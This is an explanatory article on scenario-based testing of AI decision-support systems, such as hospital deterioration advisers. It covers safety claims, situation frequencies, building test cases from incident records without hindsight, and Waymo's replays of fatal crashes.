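# Scenario-based evaluation of AI decision-support systems and the coverage limits of test sets

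## What a scenario test of a decision-support system measures

A decision-support system gives predictions, warnings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. It may warn a nurse that a patient is getting worse, suggest a route to an air traffic controller, or rank options for a military planner. Scenario-based evaluation is one way to test such a system. Evaluators take some situations from incident records (the reports, logs and investigation files that follow an accident or near miss) and construct others to be rare or stressful. They judge both the system's advice and the decision a person makes with it.

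In a test on a surgical ward, evaluators might take a past patient's record and cut it off at two in the morning, so that neither the system nor the nurse sees anything staff entered later. The system displays a risk score for the coming hours. The nurse reads the record and the score, then calls the emergency team, orders closer observation or moves on to the next patient. A panel of clinicians then grades the score and the nurse's choice separately, asking what a competent colleague could have concluded from the same information at the same hour.

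Hospitals already use systems of this kind. One of them, CONCERN, produces an hourly risk score from how often, and when, nurses check on a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a real test of this kind, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten historical intensive-care cases, with and without AI predictions. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant giving high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

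A scenario is a described situation that unfolds over time and calls for one or more decisions, such as the patient's night in the ward example. The decision point is the moment at which the evaluators request advice, here two in the morning, with only the information available by then. The reference answer is the set of choices the panel would accept, which can be a range. A test case is a scenario with fixed inputs, a procedure and a rule for grading the result. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) makes the same distinction for cars, where a fully specified scenario becomes a test case once testers add the expected behaviour and the test equipment. The paper follows the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, which also calls for the acceptable variations in that behaviour to be written down beforehand.

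The operating range, which engineers of automated cars call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions for which the makers intend the system, such as adult surgical patients with a blood-pressure reading at least every six hours. The usage distribution, which software testers call the operational profile, is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating range as a usage distribution without the frequencies. On a hospital ward, these frequencies are very uneven. Deterioration affects about 2% of US inpatient admissions, according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, so for most patients on most nights the right decision is to carry on as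 before.

### Four levels of description

Evaluators can write the same night down in more or less detail. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels for automated driving, which they called functional, logical and concrete. A fourth, the abstract level, entered the literature in 2021 between the functional and the logical, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, recount. On the ward the four levels might look like this:

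| Level | What the description contains | The ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The situation in ordinary language | A patient develops an infection two days after bowel surgery. The signs appear slowly, during a busy night shift. |
| Abstract | Machine-readable conditions that must hold | The infection precedes a rise in heart rate, which precedes a fall in blood pressure. The decision point lies between the rise and the fall. Nobody has given antibiotics yet. |
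| Logical | Parameters with ranges, sometimes with probabilities | Age 50 to 85; heart rate rising by 2 to 8 beats per minute each hour; 1 to 6 hours since the last blood-pressure reading; 4 to 10 other patients in the nurse's care. |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | Age 71; heart rate 84 at 22:00 and 104 at 02:00; last blood-pressure reading at 23:00; 7 other patients. |

Only a concrete scenario can run as a test. The functional level lets clinicians argue about hazards without reading code. The abstract level is declarative. It states which relations must hold, especially causal ones, and leaves the rest open, so two nights can satisfy it while differing in every number. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and passing one is evidence about the others only if they are alike. Evaluators often make that assumption deliberately, treating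 a group of similar scenarios as one part of the operating range, called a situation class, and testing a few of its members.

An incident record starts as a concrete scenario, with every value fixed. Evaluators can make it more general by replacing those values with ranges, as practitioners in automated driving did with recorded traffic.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the original definition of a concrete scenario leaves open whether the description fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. A hospital record contains the whole course, including what the night nurse did. If that nurse waited but the nurse in the test calls the emergency team, the record no longer matches the test from that moment on. A replayed record can therefore cleanly test only one decision per case, unless a simulator or a panel of experts supplies what would have followed.

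### Looking for faults and estimating a failure rate

Software engineers distinguish two purposes of testing, and *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) gives the standard account of them. In directed testing, which the paper calls debug testing, testers look for failures where they expect them, so that developers can fix the faults. In operational testing, they draw cases with the frequencies of actual use and record the failures. Only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of how often the system will fail, because the failure rate in use can be inferred from a sample only when the sample resembles that use. Directed testing has a reputation for finding more faults, but Frankl and colleagues say that people believe this "without any real proof".

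Whether directed testing or operational sampling finds more faults depends on where the faults are. Suppose an operating range has 100 situation classes, the budget allows 1,000 tests, and every failure falls in one class. An evaluator who spreads the tests evenly runs ten in that class. Operational sampling runs one on average if the class makes up a thousandth of real use, and 100 if it makes up a tenth. Zhao and colleagues analyze the general case and conclude that neither method is always better. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Directed testing that finds only such faults leads to many repairs but hardly improves reliability.

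In that last argument, faults are weighted by frequency alone. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the consequences of failure, which are often the reason for testing a system used on a hospital ward or in a control room. A class of cases that makes up a thousandth of use may account for most of the deaths. This seems to strengthen the case for directed testing where lives are at stake. Most scenario tests are directed, since evaluators select an incident because something went wrong or construct a case because it is hard.

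A scenario test result given as a percentage can be mistaken for the failure rate in actual use. For example, a warning system might miss 20% of deteriorating patients and raise a false alarm on 10% of stable ones. In a test set where half the patients deteriorate, 89% of its alarms are genuine. On a ward of 1,000 patients where 2% deteriorate, the same system raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients and 98 of the stable ones, so only 14% of its alarms are genuine. This calculation also assumes that the deteriorating patients in the test were typical, but evaluators may have picked them for being difficult.

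A well-known case from early 2026 involved ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which patients use to make their own decisions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and gender, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. They reported that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reported the figure as 52% of "true emergencies".

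The study's supplement shows that the 52% figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all about two conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling all six conditions gives an error rate of 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the tool fails people with emergencies, because the conditions were not chosen according to how often users have them, and sixteen variants of one written case are not equivalent to sixteen patients. The study is informative as a directed test because it shows developers a specific fault: the tool tended to judge an asthma attack less urgent because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

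The form of the question also affects the score. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put an asthma case of their own to five general-purpose models. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 runs when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they could answer in prose. With the original 60 cases and six models, prose answers did slightly worse, with 78.7% acceptable against 81.8% under the original format. Any such score therefore depends partly on the test's design, and how much is hard to predict.

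Evaluators can estimate a failure rate from directed tests if they know how often each situation class occurs and how they chose the cases within it. Zhao and colleagues point out that without this information, the remaining risk is unknown even when a test set fully meets a coverage target. Evidence from actual use would help, but it is scarce. *Factors underpinning the performance* cites a review that found 14 AI systems in clinical use for predicting patient deterioration, only one of which had a published figure for its accuracy after introduction.

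### Advice and automated action

An automated car brakes on its own, but a warning on a nurse's screen has no effect until the nurse acts on it. Because the nurse can reject good advice or accept bad advice, the accuracy of the system is not the same as the quality of the decisions.

A ward can be better off with a less accurate system if nurses can more easily tell when it is wrong. One system might be right about a yes-or-no choice 90% of the time. If nurses follow 80% of its correct advice and overrule 30% of its wrong advice, they decide correctly in 75% of cases. Another system might be right only 85% of the time, but display its reasons in a way that makes errors easier to spot. If nurses follow 95% of its correct advice and overrule 60% of its wrong advice, they decide correctly in about 90% of cases.

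These acceptance rates depend on experience with the system. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how false sepsis alerts interrupt nurses' work and eventually tire them, and about six in seven alarms were false in the ward calculation above. Accepting misleading predictions may be a worse problem than alert fatigue. Morey and colleagues found that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found across 52 clinical studies that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity, so adding a person does not reliably combine the strengths of both.

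The ward test therefore needs separate grades for the advice and the decision. Developers can use the first to find what to repair, while the second more closely reflects what happens to the patient. The ChatGPT Health study graded only the advice, since no patient read the answers and chose what to do.

### What automated driving supplies and what it does not

Automated driving has the most developed methods for scenario-based evaluation because test driving became impractical as a way to show safety. Manufacturers could show that driver-assistance systems were safe by driving many test kilometres, but Menzel and colleagues considered this uneconomic for higher levels of automation. Serious failures have to be so rare that a statistical demonstration would take millions or billions of miles. The field turned to selecting and constructing scenarios instead, and now has formal languages for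 describing them, methods for generating them and measures of how much of the operating range they exercise. Much of this carries over to decision-support systems. Evaluators can divide a hospital ward's operating range into situation classes, or search it for rare combinations of conditions, much as they would for a motorway.

Decision-support scenarios are harder to simulate than traffic scenarios. Positions and speeds describe a large part of a traffic scenario, and a simulator can calculate what follows from braking a second later. No similarly reliable model can calculate how a particular patient would respond to treatment an hour earlier, or what an adversary will do next. Grading is also harder, because clinicians may disagree about whether a warning was justified, whereas a collision is usually obvious. Unlike a simulator for a fully automated car, one for decision support also has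 to represent the user, such as a tired nurse who has already dismissed six alarms that night.

Four difficulties limit what the ward test can show about the ward. First, the cases have to match the information people had at the time, including its gaps and mistakes. Written cases are often tidier. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the ChatGPT Health cases included exact symptom durations and counts of inhaler uses, with a precision that no patient produces. Second, the system or its developers may have encountered a case before the test, which is harder to notice. The training data may have contained the record or a published account of how the night ended. Third, the events that matter most are rare and leave few records, so evaluators have to generate cases while avoiding situations that could never occur. The fourth difficulty is coverage, the share of the operating range, by some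 stated measure, that the test set exercises. Even a hundred well-made cases may not include the kind of night on which the system fails.

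## Stating the safety claim and the situations it covers

Nobody can test the sentence "the adviser is safe", because it leaves open who uses the adviser, for what, and which mistakes count. A testable claim settles these matters before anyone builds a case. Take an invented hospital that wants to introduce an adviser on escalating care. The software reads a patient's record and recommends either escalating (calling a doctor or the emergency team) or carrying on as before, and a nurse decides. The hospital expects 100,000 such decisions a year. It claims that the adviser will make fewer than one dangerous omission per 10,000 decisions, and it spells the claim out in six parts:

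| Part of the claim | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| User | Nurses on general wards, including temporary staff on night shifts |
| Decision | Whether to escalate one patient's care, after one review of the record |
| Harmful failure | A dangerous omission: the adviser recommends carrying on, or gives no recommendation, when a panel of clinicians would accept only escalation |
| Tolerated rate | Fewer than 1 per 10,000 decisions, or fewer than 10 a year at this hospital |
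| Operating range | Adults on general wards with a blood-pressure reading in the past six hours |
| System version | Version 3.2, with a fixed model, alert threshold and screen layout |

How the claim defines a decision matters because it sets the denominator of the miss rate. Suppose the adviser misses 20 patients a year over 100,000 reviews. If each review counts as one decision, the rate is 2 per 10,000 and the claim is false. If the makers count every refresh of the screen as a decision, and the screen refreshes four times per review, the same 20 misses give a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 and the claim is true.

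The failure defined here is a failure of the advice, so the hospital needs a second claim about the nurses' decisions, with its own tolerated failure rate. The hospital has to defend its choice of both rates, most naturally by comparing them with how often nurses miss such patients without the adviser.

A single failure rate also averages over very different patients. The hospital could set a separate limit for any kind of situation where it would find failures unacceptable even if they barely changed the overall rate.

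A new version of the system may have a different model, threshold or screen design, and any of these can change the advice or how nurses respond to it. The old results then support the claim only as far as someone can argue that the change was harmless.

Makers are tempted to claim a broad operating range, which is harder to test. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that flexible military decision-support systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. It recommends that commanders specify the time, place and context in which they authorize a system. This in effect writes the operating range into the order, where operators will see it.

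### From a requirement to questions with answers

"Dangerous omission" is still open to interpretation until someone breaks it down into questions about a single response. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing so. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable description of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Before testing, evaluators write down the system's users, its setting and what is out of scope, and then state what behaviour is acceptable. They break each requirement into questions that an expert can answer with yes, no or "cannot be determined".

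Their worked example is a public chatbot during a measles outbreak. One requirement is that the chatbot not increase the risk of transmission, and one criterion under that requirement is that it ask about vaccination status when this is unknown. Experts weight each criterion by the harm a bad answer could do, so failing to ask about vaccination counts for more than failing to ask a new patient's name.

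The weights help evaluators decide where to spend their effort, but the hospital's claim is about a rate of events, and a weighted score is not a rate. The hospital should also set a rule for counting the third answer, "cannot be determined", before it sees any results. With a tolerance of fewer than ten omissions a year, a dozen such cases could decide the verdict.

### Listing the situations

In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University present a method for turning experts' knowledge into written scenarios. They interviewed 17 experts from the US financial sector, two to four at a time, about their organizations' most important uses of AI. The interviews followed a worksheet that covered the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended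 outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of success. They produced six use cases, including drafting credit memos, supporting an internal call centre and filing reports of suspicious transactions.

The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand the six use cases into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics for each, and finally a narrative and an objective for the evaluators. Two team members checked every scenario by hand, and the team reviewed the output after each step so that the model would not develop unrealistic titles into full scenarios.

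A rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready covers eight areas:

- relevance and clarity of the use case
- completeness of the narrative
- quality of the objective
- assumptions about attackers
- missing perspectives
- impacts
- metrics
- less visible risks

The team included attackers because it wrote its scenarios for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The rubric's guiding questions on the quality of the objective repeat two of its questions on the use case, apparently by mistake, so anyone adopting the rubric will have to write their own questions about the objective.

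Choong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested the rubric with experts. They drew their risk categories mainly from one NIST document, and their experts came mostly from very large institutions. They also note that a bank rarely learns whether a suspicious-activity report led to an arrest, which makes it hard to connect the quality of advice with its effect.

Using these scenarios to support a safety claim raises further difficulties. The experts took "most important" to mean high potential impact, often in productivity, so their list may leave out the dull task in which a mistake does the most damage. The pipeline also produced roughly 18 scenarios for each use case, so an overall pass rate would give credit memos the same weight as call-centre questions, however often each comes up. The scenarios are also narratives without fixed input data or a reference answer, so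 they need more work before they can serve as test cases.

Expanding scenarios with a language model can also produce impossible situations. Hollek and colleagues check each generated scenario against the rules in the ontology and discard contradictory ones before an expert spends time on them. Their example is a person who is immune to measles but has never had the vaccine or the infection.

The example also shows how such a rule can go wrong. A young infant can be temporarily immune through the mother's antibodies, without vaccination or infection, so a filter with that rule would delete a group for whom measles is especially dangerous. A filter can also wrongly delete hospital records that contain errors. A patient cannot have two different blood pressures at the same moment, but a record can easily contain two because someone typed one into the wrong chart. The rules should therefore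 apply to the patient's actual condition and allow contradictions in the record. Otherwise the filter removes the cases with conflicting data that the hospital most needs.

### Estimating how often each situation occurs

The hospital sorts its decisions into four situation classes that do not overlap. The shares are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Situation class | Share | Decisions a year | Example |
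|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 90,000 | Steady readings two days after a hernia repair |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 9,000 | A mild fever and a slightly fast pulse after bowel surgery |
| Rapid deterioration | 0.9% | 900 | Blood pressure falling and breathing quickening over two hours |
| Rapid deterioration with conflicting data | 0.1% | 100 | The same decline in a patient whose heart medication keeps the pulse near normal |

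Logs are the obvious source for such shares. Two nurses could sort 2,000 randomly chosen past reviews by written rules. They would find about 1,800 routine cases, enough to estimate that class's share well, but only about two in the rarest class. Two cases in 2,000 are compatible with a true share of roughly 0.01% to 0.36%, so the hospital might face between a dozen and 360 such decisions a year.

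Reading more records at random is a slow way to find missing situations. It is quicker to search the whole year's log for sharp changes in vital signs, read every hit, and then read a random sample of the remaining records to estimate how many relevant cases the search missed. Even so, the log contains only what staff entered, so a patient can appear stable because nobody took the two o'clock readings.

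Interviews fill some of these gaps. A nurse asked about the last patient she nearly missed may mention two patients with the same surname, or a daughter who insisted that her father was not himself. The record is unlikely to have a field for either. People remember dramatic nights better than ordinary ones, though, so interviews are better for finding situations than for counting them.

Where the logs contain too little data, experts in a workshop can estimate rough frequencies. It helps to ask for counts ("how many in your last fifty shifts?") instead of percentages, and to collect each expert's answer before the group discusses it. The organizers can include a few questions that the logs already answer, to see whose estimates deserve more trust. The result should be a range, and if the claim holds at one end but fails at the other, the hospital needs better data on frequency before it needs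 more test cases.

All of these estimates describe the ward before the adviser arrived. If nurses later consult it mainly about patients who worry them, the share of routine decisions will fall and the old frequencies will be wrong.

For some systems, there is very little data for estimating how often each situation occurs. CSET notes that data about combat are scarce, and that no system can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do. An enemy can also seek out the situations that a planning tool handles worst, so past frequencies may be a poor guide even where they exist. The makers of such a tool would do better to claim a failure rate for each situation class and omit the overall rate.

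### Why the mix of cases matters

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has been scored on two different mixes of cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the results alongside a paper in *Science*. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the evaluation. The system receives a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, and must ask questions and order tests until it commits to an answer. A "gatekeeper" replies using the full case, and invents a realistic result if the case doesn't include one. A "judge" then rates the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

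Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.

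The system was well ahead on both sets, but neither lead predicts what would happen on the hospital's wards, where nine in ten decisions concern patients for whom nothing has changed. Every case in the benchmark has a diagnosis to find, so the scores don't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. The study also compared the system with individual physicians working without specialist teams, and EconoTimes points out that the scores do not show whether it would improve decisions in a hospital.

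Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told her why multiple-choice tests are unrealistic: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

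Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, turn a similar complaint into six differences between medical benchmarks and safe triage:

| | Typical benchmark | Safe triage |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A complete history assembled by experts | A sparse history that grows over time |
| Cost of errors | All errors count the same | A missed emergency costs far more than a false alarm |
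| Task | Choose from a closed set of answers | Decide what to ask next and when to stop |
| Case mix | Patients whom someone has already screened | Anyone who walks in |
| Disclosure | Actors who reveal everything | Patients who leave out what matters |
| Main measure | Average diagnostic accuracy | Missed cases of conditions that no one may miss |

Microsoft's benchmark represents the task better than most, since the system has to choose its own questions. It also records the price of the tests, though not the harm from a missed emergency. It still gives the system clearer information than it might get in practice, because the gatekeeper answers from a finished case report. A trial with 1,298 members of the public, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. Three language models, all now outdated, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios from curated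 text, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem themselves.

The six differences concern AI that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement, and Sivanathan and colleagues explicitly exclude tools that advise clinicians. Incomplete disclosure should do less harm on the ward, because a nurse can notice that a patient is grey and sweating even if the record omits it. The points about case mix and the unequal harm from different errors apply unchanged to tools that advise clinicians.

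Two studies of screened patients are useful examples for anyone writing an operating range. In a trial of AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, staff had already decided that none of the 100 patients needed emergency care. In a study of autonomous primary care, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the system's confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0% of the encounters left out of that figure.

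A threshold of this kind is legitimate if the system also gives no advice below it in real use. The claim must then cover what happens to the patients for whom the system gives no advice. The hospital's claim counts silence as an omission when the patient needed escalation, so staying silent on hard cases cannot improve the adviser's results.

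## Building test cases from incident records

The hospital now has a claim, an operating range and a rough idea of how often each kind of situation occurs. It still needs cases, and its incident records are the obvious place to look. They contain details that nobody would think to invent, such as a blood sample that sat in a tray for an hour. To turn records into test cases, evaluators work through seven steps:

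1. Define the population of records: which wards, which years and which kinds of report.
2. Choose cases by a rule that someone wrote down before reading them, such as every unplanned transfer to intensive care in 2024.
3. Rebuild the timeline, noting when each thing happened and when staff could first see it.
4. Fix the decision points.
5. Remove everything that became known after each decision point.
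6. Fill gaps openly, marking each value as recorded, inferred or invented.
7. Have a second person check the finished case against the record.

Without a written rule for selecting incidents, people choose the ones they remember, which tend to be dramatic. Evaluators should also count the records they discard. If 40 patients fit the rule but nine have charts too incomplete to use, the results cover only the 31 with usable charts, and charts from chaotic nights are more likely to be incomplete.

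### Accidents in the work and failures of AI

Hospital accident records, which long predate AI, show where clinical work goes wrong, for example when a patient bleeds slowly overnight and nobody connects the signs. Other records describe failures that an AI system caused, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose. Evaluators should build separate test sets from the two kinds of record. The first set tests whether a decision-support system would help where people struggled, and the second tests whether it repeats another system's mistake, which may be one that no nurse would make.

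Public collections of AI failures include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incident Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. Many of their entries would be hard to turn into test cases. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. MIT lists incomplete reports among the likely reasons for the low agreement. A selection rule such as "all severe incidents" could therefore produce quite different test sets depending on who applied it.

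The separation gets harder once a hospital introduces an adviser. A nurse who waited may have done so because the adviser recommended it, and the accident then belongs partly in both sets. Once the adviser is in use, the hospital should therefore include in every incident record what the adviser displayed and which version was running.

### One incident, from report to test case

Take the 71-year-old from the ward example, two days after bowel surgery. Suppose that he went to intensive care at 06:10 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the join in his bowel had leaked. Three weeks later an investigator wrote:

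> At 02:00 the patient was showing early signs of sepsis, but the nurse noted only a fast pulse and failed to escalate.

Anyone who reads this sentence knows the answer. It contains a diagnosis that nobody made until 05:50. The word "early" implies that worse followed, and "only" and "failed to" give away what the nurse should have done. The repaired version contains what the chart contained at the time:

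> 02:00. Pulse 104 (84 at 22:00). Temperature 37.8 °C. Patient awake, says his abdomen is sore, "same as yesterday". Last blood pressure 118/72, at 23:00.

To write the repaired version, the evaluators need two times for every item:

| Item | Happened | Staff could see it | In the case at 02:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 118/72 | 23:00 | 23:00 | Yes |
| Blood sample with a worrying result | 01:20 | 03:05 | Only that someone took a sample |
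| Pulse 104, temperature 37.8 °C | 02:00 | 02:00 | Yes |
| Nurse's note: "looked grey at 2, was worried" | 02:00 | 05:40 | No |
| Blood pressure 92/55 | 03:30 | 03:30 | No |
| Doctor diagnoses sepsis | 05:50 | 05:50 | No |

The blood sample result is the easiest item to get wrong. Hospital databases often file a result under the time someone took the sample, so a program that deletes everything after 02:00 would leave this result in.

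The nurse's late note is harder to classify. She may well have seen that the patient looked grey, but she wrote the note when he was already very ill, and by then her memory of 02:00 may have changed. The adviser could not have read the note at 02:00, so it stays out of the adviser's input. But a nurse at the bedside could have seen the patient's colour, so the evaluators could give the case to some nurses with the observation and to others without it, and report both results.

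A case can also reveal its outcome through the choice of facts. The investigator mentioned the patient's pulse because of what happened later, and left out that it had reached 101 the previous afternoon after a walk down the corridor. If evaluators work from the report alone, every fact in the case will point to the outcome. They should rebuild the night from the original chart and use the report only to find the right pages. They should also check file names and summary fields, since a discharge code or a file called "missed_sepsis_07" gives the outcome away. One quick check is to show the finished case to clinicians who don't know the incident and ask what happened next. If clinicians guess the outcome more confidently from the case than from the raw chart, the case still reveals it.

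Nobody counted the patient's breathing rate after 22:00, so the test case should leave it blank. Someone who knows the diagnosis would find a fast rate plausible, and filling one in would give away the answer. If a value is missing only because a page was lost later, the evaluators can run the case with several values and report how much the advice changes.

The second person should work from the chart, without the first person's notes, and trace each line of the case to its source and time. They can also confirm that the case lies inside the operating range. This one does, because the last blood-pressure reading was three hours old and the claim covers readings up to six hours old.

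Some incident records are not yet fit to be turned into test cases. On 28 February 2026 an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated information about targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

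Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that the Pentagon would not publish it until after 3 November at the earliest. Without the findings, outsiders cannot establish what the staff saw on their screens, or when. Whether the software was supposed to flag old data is also disputed. Anyone who built a test case now would therefore have to guess both the inputs and the standard for judging the advice.

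### What incident records leave out

Careful editing removes hindsight from the text of a case but not from the selection of cases, because investigators write reports about nights when something went wrong. If the hospital builds 50 cases from its incident reports and escalation was right in all of them, an adviser that recommends escalating every patient scores 50 out of 50, even though it would recommend escalation 100,000 times a year on the wards.

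The test set therefore needs uneventful cases, and the best ones resemble the incidents at the decision point. For the 71-year-old, the evaluators could search for every patient whose pulse rose above 100 on the second night after bowel surgery. If they found 40 patients and three had deteriorated, the other 37 cases would test whether the system raises false alarms. They would also help the panel that sets the reference answer, because a nurse's decision to wait looks more reasonable when compared with 37 similar cases that turned out well.

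Near misses are largely absent from the files too. When a nurse notices the problem in time and a doctor treats it, often nobody fills in a form. These cases are valuable because they show that someone could recognize the danger from the information available. Some leave traces elsewhere in the record, such as a burst of urgent blood tests at three in the morning followed by a normal day. The number of reports also depends on how readily staff file them. A ward that reports most incidents can look more dangerous than one that reports few, and it will supply more of the test cases.

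The chart also cannot show what would have happened if the nurse had called at 02:00. The surgeon might have operated by 04:00, or a tired junior doctor might have examined the patient and also decided to wait.

The same difficulty can make good advice look bad. Suppose a nurse does call, the patient gets antibiotics within the hour, and he is well by morning. In the chart this looks much like a false alarm. Evaluators who labelled cases by outcome would penalize the adviser for recommending the call that may have saved the patient. Advice that nobody followed is just as hard to judge. If the adviser recommended escalation, the nurse overruled it and the patient recovered, the advice may still have been right given what anyone knew at the time.

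### Waymo's replay of fatal crashes

Automated driving addresses part of this problem with simulators. The fullest historical example comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life*, the researchers stopped at 2017 because more recent crashes might not have had complete records.

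The researchers started from every fatal crash in Chandler, which left little room for picking flattering ones. The city also overlapped with the area where Waymo was already carrying passengers, so the records largely matched the operating range, but the sample was small. National crash databases are much larger, but their mix of crashes is different. Even compared with the rest of the Phoenix area, Chandler had a larger share of crashes between crossing or turning vehicles. A hospital has to make a similar choice between its own few incidents and a national archive of incidents mostly from other hospitals.

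From 107 crashes, the researchers arrived at 72:

| Stage | Crashes left | Roles left |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes in Chandler, 2008–2017 | 107 | |
| Records available | 92 | |
| Road not substantially changed since | 91 | 166 |
| Role is that of a car or other light vehicle without a trailer | | 110 |
| Road has a usable map and a speed limit of 45 mph or less | 72 | 91 |

A role is the part that one road user played in the crash. Most of the exclusions are easy to defend. The software can't replace motorcyclists or pedestrians, who accounted for 46 of the 56 roles removed for the type of road user or vehicle. The speed limit matched the conditions in which Waymo then operated without a driver, but the results therefore don't apply to faster roads. Nobody can tell whether the 15 crashes without records differed from the rest.

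Scanlon and colleagues classified the roles as initiator or responder. The initiator made the first surprising move, for example by turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder had to react to it. These roles are separate from legal fault. Where a crash had two suitable vehicles, the researchers replaced each driver in turn.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. Its engineers did not know how the software was designed, why the work was being done or which company would run the simulations. A hospital could do the same by giving its charts to someone who has never seen the adviser in use.

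Replacing the original driver with Waymo's software could change the timing of the encounter. If the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit, the software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore shifted its approach so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other car. They also assumed that the other driver would not try to avoid the crash, which generally makes the test harder.

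They also disclosed gaps in the records. When they didn't know exactly when a traffic light had changed from green to amber, they tried the possible timings in half-second steps. If any of them led to a crash, they reported the one with the highest injury risk. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
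|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another vehicle turned left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by about a quarter in one of those four (from 48% to 37%) and by more than 90% in another (from 11% to 0.7%). The software avoided 32 crashes as responder, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving.

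Software that reliably follows the rules of the road will pass most of the initiator tests almost automatically, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap. The perfect score for initiators is therefore limited evidence of safety. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may cause crashes in ways that people don't, and an archive of human crashes can't contain those. A hospital's incident files have the same limit. They record many mistakes made by tired people, and an AI adviser may avoid all of them while making new ones.

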